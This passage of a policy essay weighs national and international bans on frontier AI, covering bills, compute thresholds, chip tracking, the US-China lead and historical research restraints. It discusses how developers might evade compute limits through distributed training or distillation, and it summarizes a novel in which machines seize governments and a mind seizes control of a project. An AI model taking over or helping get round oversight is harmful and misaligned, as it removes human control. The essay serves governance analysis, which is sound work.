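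Sobel's bill faces a different difficulty, because British bills from MPs outside the government seldom become law unless ministers give them time in Parliament. Many of the politicians who signed ControlAI's statement could also vote against life sentences without breaking their word. The bill may have more influence as a source of wording for other laws. Ministers who wanted a narrower law could, for example, copy only its emergency power to switch off a dangerous model.

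## When one country bans AI alone, as in The Robots of Gotham

The Sanders and Casar bill and ControlAI's draft would each bind a single country while others carried on. In *The Robots of Gotham*, a thriller set in Chicago in March 2083, Todd McAulty imagined how such a ban might turn out. McAulty is the pen name of John O'Neill, a Canadian magazine editor and former software company manager, according to SF Encyclopedia's *O'Neill, John*. In The Qwillery's *Interview with Todd McAulty* (2018), he says his first draft felt unrealistic until he worked out how independent machines had changed the whole world, not just the United States.

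### The ban and the war

While it was still one country, the United States in McAulty's novel outlawed all autonomous machine intelligences and all research into them, according to Amazing Stories' *The Robots of Gotham by Todd McAulty*. A Goodreads review adds that the country had been an early leader in the field and refused to recognize AIs as sentient beings. A law that broad would presumably cover a robot truck driver that made its own decisions, while the 2026 bills probably would not.

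The law left room for machines that people control. In the war, the Americans fought in mechs, giant walking war machines with human pilots. In the opening chapter of McAulty's novel, excerpted on The Portalist, each mech combines hundreds of systems, some of them partly autonomous, and both sides use electronic attacks to confuse or slow them. In McAulty's story *The Ambient Intelligence*, published in Lightspeed and set about two months after the novel, an American combat suit maps a robot's likely moves, and its wearer lets it guide him. American engineers seem to have kept a good deal of clever software as long as a person was in charge. ControlAI's draft similarly leaves room for AI research that a person approves.

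McAulty tells much of the history through Paul the Pirate, an intelligent machine in Jamaica who blogs about politics. In a passage McAulty shared with The Qwillery, Paul writes that fascist machine regimes in Venezuela, Argentina, Bolivia and Panama formed the San Cristobal Coalition in April 2080 and invaded Manhattan on 20 October. The island fell in less than twelve hours. The invaders converted New York's device factories to make war machines, and their robots spread across the eastern half of the country. The Americans fought back in Iowa, Atlanta and Louisiana, with terrible losses, and had halted the invasion by the Memphis Ceasefire in December 2082.

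Other accounts suggest a more one-sided defeat. According to Publishers Weekly, the United States loses quickly, and according to the publisher's jacket copy, it sues for peace after long years of war. The war lasted 26 months, so "quickly" is misleading, and Paul's version is at least McAulty's own text. The combat suits also suggest a closer fight. American engineers designed them near the end of the war, and in the Lightspeed story they were so effective that the ceasefire terms required every one to be destroyed.

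By 2083 the country has nonetheless split into four parts, according to Empress Eve (2018) in *Book Review*: Manhattan, now a kingdom ruled by robots; the Occupied States, a conflict zone under a "Machine Cabal"; a Free Zone with an elected human president; and the Union of Post-American States, which has an appointed human leader. A quarter of the country is under foreign occupation according to the jacket copy, but most of it is according to Publishers Weekly. In the Lightspeed story, the coalition's army has already withdrawn and left international peacekeepers behind, many of them Venezuelan.

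It is less clear that the ban caused all this. SF Encyclopedia says the occupation is "seemingly due" to the ban, because it left the country open to robot invasion. The reviewer Steven H Silver found it hard to tell how the political splits came about. In his passage on the war's origins, Paul mentions the ruined state of America's alliances, the coalition's campaign to spread suspicion, and the powerful interests that backed it, but not the ban. The ban probably better explains how the Americans had to fight than why anyone invaded.

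### The countries without a ban

Most other countries in the novel lose their human governments without an American-style war. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Robots of Gotham by Todd McAulty*, the first machine coup against a human government came in 2079, and most of the other human governments soon collapsed and were replaced by machines. Booklist's *Book Review* (2018) says machine intelligences rule most of the world by 2083, and Library Journal says they hold most of its economic power. A few machine rulers won elections, but most are dictators.

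The United States loses much of its territory, but an elected human president still governs some of what remains. The ban might look like a partial success to a voter who cared mainly about keeping humans in power, but probably not to a voter in Chicago, where few residents are left and foreign drones fly overhead.

McAulty's novel also includes a middle way between banning AI and being ruled by it. One Goodreads reviewer complains that Canada handles its machines sensibly while other nations either fall to machine dictators or ban AI. The hero, Barry Simcoe, is a Canadian businessman whose closest allies include several robots, and McAulty told The Qwillery that he had come to see friendship as the book's real subject. He probably didn't set out to argue for or against a ban.

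His machines also pose a different danger from the one that worries supporters of the 2026 bills. They behave much like people, forming governments, signing ceasefires and keeping diplomats. Paul explains their crimes as a simple matter of power, in a passage that appears in Black Gate's *Making our Journey to Machine Domination More Fun* (2019). The superintelligence that the MIRI researchers fear might have no interest in governing anyone, and a human army could not fight it to a standstill.

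### What makes the ban fail

McAulty's America does badly because other countries keep building intelligent machines, those machines are good at war, and no treaty restrains them.

If one country banned AI in reality, others would also keep building it, at least at first. Scher and colleagues say that a halt has to cover every country, because otherwise only the cautious ones stop. But far fewer countries matter than in the novel, where even Bolivia and Panama have machine governments. Scher and colleagues name one close rival, China, and estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but no other country was bound to, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

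It is harder to say whether AI decides wars, even in the novel. In the opening chapter, a piloted American mech destroys an autonomous Venezuelan robot that a missile had already hit. The invaders' early success owes a lot to surprise and to the factories they captured. In the real world, a ban on superintelligence would let an army keep most of its automated weapons, because drone guidance software takes far less computation to train than a frontier model. The army would lose access to the most capable general models, but those may matter more for planning and hacking than on a battlefield.

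The United States also has nuclear weapons, so a rival with better AI would still have strong reasons not to invade unless that AI could defeat the deterrent, for example by finding submarines or disabling command systems. Scher and colleagues list this ability among the dangers of advanced AI, because a government that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first. A unilateral ban is therefore much riskier if the rival is close to building such an AI than if it is only a few months ahead in office software.

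The missing treaty is the least realistic part of the comparison. In the Lightspeed story, a robot facing destruction appeals to the charter of the Helsinki Trustees, which guarantees equal rights to autonomous beings, organic or machine. Anyone who proposed a worldwide ban in 2083 would have to persuade machine governments to outlaw themselves. Today every government consists of people, who would all lose power to a machine that nobody controlled.

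The American decision to give up biological weapons, which Bill Joy admired, is one encouraging precedent for going first. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons program for years. The United States could tolerate that because it had other ways to deter an attack. A country that had given up superintelligence could not so easily tolerate a rival's secret program to build it.

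### The American lead and the six months

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company reaches the level at which the Americans stopped. They do not mean that superintelligence would arrive then, and they add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from it.

Their estimate, from November 2025, is close to one the research group Epoch AI published in January 2026. Epoch found that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind. American companies also don't release some of their strong models, such as the OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face break-in, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead.

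Other measures give different results. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used scores from a website where people pick the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The top American model led the top Chinese one by about 9% in January 2024 and by less than 2% in February 2025. Ordinary users may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal in long programming tasks, so this measure probably makes the race look closer than it is.

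The American lead in hardware is much larger. The United States had about 75% of the total performance of the big AI computing clusters that Epoch's researchers could identify in March 2025, and China had about 15%. During a pause, American companies could still use their chips to run existing models, and they could restart training fairly quickly if the pause ended. But chipmakers that lost their largest customers at home would have a strong reason to lobby for looser export controls, and if they succeeded, the pause would help China directly.

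How a pause affects when superintelligence arrives depends on both China's speed and how far it trails the United States. Suppose American companies are 24 months from superintelligence and Chinese companies are six months behind, with 30 months of work left at their present pace. These figures are made up, but they show how sensitive the result is.

| What happens | Months until superintelligence |
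| --- | --- |
| Nobody pauses | 24 |
| The US stops and China keeps its present pace | 30 |
| The US stops and China slows by a third | 45 |
| The US stops and China speeds up by a quarter | 24 |

If China keeps working at the same speed, the pause delays superintelligence by the length of the American lead. If China slows by a third because it has no American work to learn from, the delay grows to 21 months. If China speeds up, perhaps by hiring American researchers who have lost their jobs, the pause might achieve nothing. And if the United States resumed as soon as China caught up, it would have lost the lead that might have let it slow down later for safety.

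A lead measured in months matters more when AI is advancing quickly. Six months of development in late 2026 probably brings considerably more progress than six months did in 2024. A country that gives up a six-month lead therefore loses a bigger advantage, and the time is more useful to anyone who can use it for safety research or negotiation.

### How much China learns from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to make a model reason well. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing products.

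American companies say that Chinese developers distill their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China, but Anthropic's figures are specific enough to take seriously.

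They show that distillation happened, but not how much of China's progress depends on it. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied deliberate distillation but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has also done more than copy. It has published new ways to make training cheaper, which other developers, including American ones, have studied. Distillation probably shortens the gap by some months, and it may help the weaker Chinese companies more than the strongest.

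The effect of an American halt on distillation would depend on what the law covered. If it stopped only new training, the existing American models would stay on sale, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them. They would catch up with the best of those models about as fast as before. Going further would be harder, because they would have no better model to imitate and would have to pay for every failed experiment themselves. They would also lose the clues they get from seeing which American approaches succeed.

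The Sanders and Casar bill could go further, because its ban on possessing systems with precursor traits might take the strongest American models off the market. Chinese companies would then lose access to those models much sooner, though they could still distill from answers they had already collected. American businesses would lose the models too, which is a large sacrifice for slowing a competitor by an unknown amount.

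So the six-month estimate is probably a bit pessimistic about a halt. It is a reasonable guess at how long China would take to catch up, but it doesn't account for how much China might slow down once it had to lead.

### If China builds it first

Amodei objects to a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The usual reply is that an AI nobody controls will harm whoever builds it, so neither country can win the race. McAulty's Lightspeed story has a version of this argument, in which a huge machine project in Lake Michigan gives rise to a growing mind that nobody seems to have planned. One robot that worked on the project says the mind seized control of it and made it kill.

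The reply is a strong argument for a treaty. Chinese leaders would have as much to lose from an uncontrollable system as American ones, so they have a selfish reason to stop. But it doesn't show that the United States should stop alone. If China would build the same uncontrollable system a year later, an American ban would only delay the disaster. And if the Chinese system turned out to be controllable, the Chinese government would control it.

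The case for stopping alone depends largely on how likely it is that the first superintelligence escapes control. Suppose that China dominating the world with a controlled superintelligence would be a fifth as bad as human extinction, and that a controlled American one would do no harm. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. If we use the upper figure as the risk of extinction if the Americans race, and China would build superintelligence later if they stopped, the extra time would have to cut the risk to about 6% before stopping was the better choice. Few people would expect a six-month delay to reduce the risk that much.

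Scher and colleagues start from a far higher risk, opening with the claim in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. If the risk is 95%, stopping is better as soon as the delay brings it below about 94%. So the same made-up value for Chinese dominance supports Amodei's position at his estimate of the risk and a unilateral halt at MIRI's. The two sides differ mostly about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, so better information about China would not settle the disagreement.

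This calculation leaves out some effects that favor stopping. An American halt might remove much of the pressure on Chinese companies to hurry, so they could take more care. It might also make an American treaty offer more believable. But a government that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation, and China might benefit from the halt without giving anything in return.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, but they consider racing worse. Still, they do not recommend that the United States halt alone. They describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that everyone stopped but sees little point in stopping first. They note that Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because superintelligence would come even without him. The American government has so far reasoned the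 same way.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

No country has banned building frontier AI, but Italy briefly lost access to ChatGPT while its neighbors kept it. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' data. OpenAI responded by blocking visitors from Italy.

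The company restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The Garante was enforcing privacy law and was not trying to stop AI development. Even so, one medium-sized country got a leading AI company to make changes within a month.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, measured the ban's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere so that anything affecting all of Europe would cancel out. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered.

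The recovery seems to have come partly from people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier trends matched its own, a method known as synthetic control. They found a significant increase in Italians' use of bypass tools, measured through Google searches and use of the anonymity network Tor. The economists concluded that the disruption came from the time people spent trying to regain access.

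A fall of half is surprisingly large for a product that was only four months old. It would mean either that many programmers already depended on ChatGPT or that they spent much of those two days looking for a workaround. The two economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reports more mixed results. It uses daily data on the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The larger sample is better evidence, so the fall of half is not a reliable measure of the effect of losing ChatGPT.

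Investors seem to have expected the ban to do some lasting harm. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned roughly 9% less during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Share prices reflect guesses about the future, and in April 2023 nobody knew how long the ban would last or whether other countries would copy it.

A similar block in late 2026 would probably disrupt work much more. In 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT for code snippets and explanations, whereas now they can hand whole tasks to AI agents. A company that had reorganized its work around agents could not go back to the old way in two days. But workers would have more alternatives, because anyone can download and run several strong models without visiting a blocked website.

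Italy's block on ChatGPT is weak evidence about how a ban on building AI would work. Italians could get around the block with a VPN because ChatGPT was still running in the United States. An American law against training larger models would bind the developers, and users could not reach a model that had never been trained. The law's weak point would be that developers in other countries could still train such models.

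Italy faced that problem too in January 2025, when the Garante ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot for similar privacy reasons. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians with a powerful enough computer could download a copy and run it at home.

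## Limits on computing power and on research

A law against training larger models has to set a size limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limit on what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that, so they count training operations instead, which a developer can calculate in advance. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Roughly two are for predicting the next token and four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure.

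Arms control has also used numerical limits as stand-ins for danger. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. Negotiators like numbers because a number leaves less to argue about than a description of a dangerous weapon.

### The limits on one scale

| Training operations | What would happen above this level | Models somewhat above it |
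| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: inspectors must approve and monitor the run | Small models, harmless so far |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: no further training of models that predate the agreement | GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, 5 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | US Act: pause, then a charter | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25; Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | S. 2938: government testing | Claude Opus 4, perhaps 1.5 × 10^26; Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 |

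The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is the mildest of these rules and has the highest threshold. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would let companies train models of any size, but developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, data and weights on request. They could not release a system without taking part, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests to release a system, however, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

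Scher and colleagues set the MIRI limits well below what companies already do, as a safety margin. In mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Many have public weights that nobody can withdraw, so the draft would leave those models in use and limit their further training.

Epoch's list, also from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and 22 more that might belong there. Companies often say too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch infers the compute from a model's test scores. For models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. Outsiders could therefore spot a model far over a legal limit, but they would need the company's records for one near the line.

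The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Companies have published little about the compute used for later models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 took a few times 10^27 operations. Epoch AI had earlier projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

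More compute doesn't always mean more ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training (fine-tuning) a smaller model. A rule based on the number of training operations would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more dangerous of the two.

### Sixteen chips, ten thousand chips

The MIRI draft also bars anyone from running more than 16 H100-equivalents of chips without supervision, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit so that an unsupervised owner could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

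The calculation assumes that each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second but manages only half that in training, because it spends much of the time waiting for data. Sixteen chips then do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations takes about 630,000 seconds, or just over 7 days, and one of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long.

The chip speed is right only for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on the more precise 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit ones. Training is harder to keep stable with 8-bit numbers, and a developer who stayed with 16 bits would need four years instead of two. Switching to 8 bits wouldn't reduce the official count, because the draft uses either the actual operation count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

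| H100 chips | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

(All at half speed with 8-bit numbers.)

The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. On paper, it could pass the MIRI limit in about eleven minutes. A real run would take longer, because no company would devote a whole site to one job that efficiently. Even so, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could train more than 20 models the size of GPT-4 every month. Inspectors could not count on a slow training run to give them much warning.

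### How a fixed limit wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, so 10^24 operations would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now. That is slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the developer would have far better methods than OpenAI had then. At the MIRI draft's lower threshold, an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations would in three years match a run of 2.7 × 10^23 today, close to the compute used for GPT-3.

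Much of the gain in efficiency may come from better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. By his best guess for the rate of progress, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks developers got a large part of the improvement by filtering their data, paying specialists for it, and generating some of it with other models.

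Distillation, which uses a strong model to train a smaller one, is the hardest case for a compute limit. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the original training compute. The MIRI draft would leave today's strongest models running, so developers could still use them to train small ones. However, it would restrict training runs above 10^22 operations to methods on an approved list, and officials could leave distillation off that list.

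Developers can also use more computation after training. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and often answer better when they run longer. This computation doesn't count toward a training limit. Epoch AI found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. But someone has to pay for the extra computation every time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of it may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

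Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, also worries about distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites. Sixty groups of 16 chips could in principle do in twelve days what one group does in two years. The draft would treat chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but someone would have to detect them first. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though he admits that a competent developer might evade the providers' monitoring.

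### How fast it is happening

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

Later estimates are much further apart. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and reports a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. Its author, Aaron Scher, expected about 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50, though he added that it might change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several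 measurements, including 3.2-fold a year. The 3.2-fold figure is based on the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

The newest direct measurement of algorithmic progress seems to be the lowest. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates it at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

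These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because Gundlach isolates better algorithms, while Scher counts everything that lets a later model match an earlier one with less computation, including better data, post-training and copying from stronger models. A limit on operations stops none of these, so the broader measure is more relevant to a legislator, even though its margin of error is very large. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that a few wastefully trained models, such as Grok, had inflated the result, but Scher replied that he found rates of 16-fold or more even in groups without those models. Tenfold a year is probably a reasonable planning figure.

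| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | What 10^24 operations would buy in three years, in today's terms | Time until 10^24 buys what 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4's total) buys now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4 × 10^24 | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 2.7 × 10^25 | Nearly 6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^27 | Under 3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 2 × 10^29 | 18 months |

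All of this assumes that research continues at its present pace, but a ban on large training runs might slow it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models grow: the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which means training on more data relative to the size of the model. If companies could no longer scale up, they would stop getting gains of this kind. But Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as many.

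### Why drafters turn to research

Officials could keep lowering the limit. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could only propose a new definition, and Congress would have to pass it.

If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, the limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 operations within three years to hold ability steady. Sixteen H100 chips can do 10^21 operations in about 18 hours. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible or desirable.

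They therefore want to restrict research too, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. They fear a sudden jump in efficiency as well as the steady erosion of the limits. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to two years' progress in one step. A method other than deep learning might need so few chips that a limit on compute would achieve very little.

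The draft would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, distributed training, making AI chips and designing better ones. Officials would classify each topic as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work, and each country would set its own penalties. Applied research, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted. A scientist who made a restricted discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

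ControlAI's British draft is narrower. It would make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, but people could generally still publish better algorithms. The draft would therefore let the ordinary erosion of limits on computing power continue, while trying to prevent it from speeding up. Barnett's reason to worry most about automation is that rules for human researchers achieve much less once AI systems can do the research. AI systems already do a growing share of it.

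### Research restraints that people have tried

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or from tumor viruses might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and ended the pause. Most work could resume with precautions suited to its risk, while a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health wrote similar rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the risks turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared.

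As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. It lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody was yet selling the results. Compliance weakened once laboratories were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the Institutes had not yet certified.

Nuclear physicists had a harder time restricting publication. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists began withholding their papers on fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had vanished from American journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

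The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. This didn't stop the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project and tested a bomb in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists who knew no secrets to design a bomb, and they had a plausible design within three years. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the courts never settled whether the default secrecy is constitutional.

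Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, mainly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. In the MIRI draft, chips are the equivalent bottleneck. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a developer needs, while no discovery has let anyone build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium.

The closest precedent may be encryption, where the US government also restricted algorithms. Until 1996 its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991. It quickly spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case.

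A 2020 survey of 96 countries with policies on heritable gene editing of human embryos found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and nobody has publicly announced another such birth.

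This restraint has held fairly well, partly because doctors find the practice repugnant and the medical benefits are small. When He Jiankui broke the rule, he harmed or endangered three children. Someone who broke a ban on AI research might publish an algorithm that thousands of people could use the next day. The proposal by Scher and colleagues needs near-perfect compliance, and of these restraints, only the one that lasted seven months achieved that.

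There are also more people to restrain than there were for recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical, but about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

### Academic freedom and open publication

A ban on teaching and publishing would fall heavily on universities, which have few chips and so have a particular interest in efficiency. A professor may not know whether an idea will save compute until she has tried it. Publishing also helps other scientists find mistakes. Article VIII of the MIRI draft expressly protects applied work such as medical diagnosis but doesn't mention safety research. Some safety research could lead to better training methods, for example by explaining how networks learn.

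The law is another obstacle. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance, and the German constitution explicitly protects research and teaching. The Chinese government could silence its researchers much more easily, so the rule would be hardest to apply in the democracies that would have to propose it.

Supporters can reply that AI research is already less open than it was, since the leading companies publish few of their best training methods for commercial reasons, and that the draft would restrict only a narrow part of computer science. This is a fair reply where companies are concerned, but it does not address the case of a graduate student whose field becomes illegal halfway through her doctorate.

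The approved list of methods might make some of this unnecessary. Runs above 10^22 could use only listed techniques, so nobody could legally test a new one at scale. If the biggest gains appear only in large models, as Gundlach's team argues, that rule would prevent many of them without censorship. Drafters could then limit the criminal law to automated research and to secret experiments on large clusters. The limit would still erode, but more slowly, and governments would have to accept that it might last years instead of decades.

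### Stopping construction

Legislators can also restrict data centers. The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's moratorium, from March 2026, covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of machines or cools its hardware with liquid.

Twenty megawatts can power enough chips to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 in under a day. Epoch AI lists an Amazon site for Anthropic with the capacity of 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, 20 megawatts would run nearly 13,000 H100s.

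The bill would halt all new construction and upgrades on the day it became law, but existing sites could keep operating. On paper, Colossus 2 could perform about 10^28 operations in three months, more than twenty times the total used to train Grok 4. The moratorium would therefore cap training compute, but companies could still make at least one more large jump before reaching the cap. Work on Meta's planned Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would stop at whatever stage it was in.

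The conditions for lifting the moratorium concern daily life more than superintelligence. Congress would have to pass laws under which the government reviews AI products before release, workers share in the gains, and new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. Data center builders would have to use union labor, and affected communities could refuse a project. The bill would also forbid the export of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has them, so the ban would cover most U.S. allies as well as China.

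Local voters have gone further than Congress. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states on 3 November. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Landes counts fewer measures that passed, probably because voters could also oppose a data center by rejecting a measure that would have allowed it.

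Opponents cited water use and air pollution as well as bills and noise. Whatever their reasons, their votes can slow the growth of computing power, especially since a very large site already takes about two years to build. But a company that loses in one town can try the next. It could also pay for its own power plant, recycle its water and put up a sound barrier. Many of these voters might then have no objection, although the site's chips would train the same models.

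## How compliance would be checked

Inspectors would find it hard to enforce a limit on training operations directly, because they can't see the operations from outside a building, so most proposals have them track chips instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements and sorts the work into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding old ones, and monitoring what all of them do. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, expect the search for old chips to fail first if the legal limits keep falling.

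### From the factory to the data center

New chips would be the easiest part to check, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can make the kind of processor that most AI chips use. Those plants depend on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC does most of the packaging that joins the two. Inspectors at fairly few sites could therefore count nearly every new chip.

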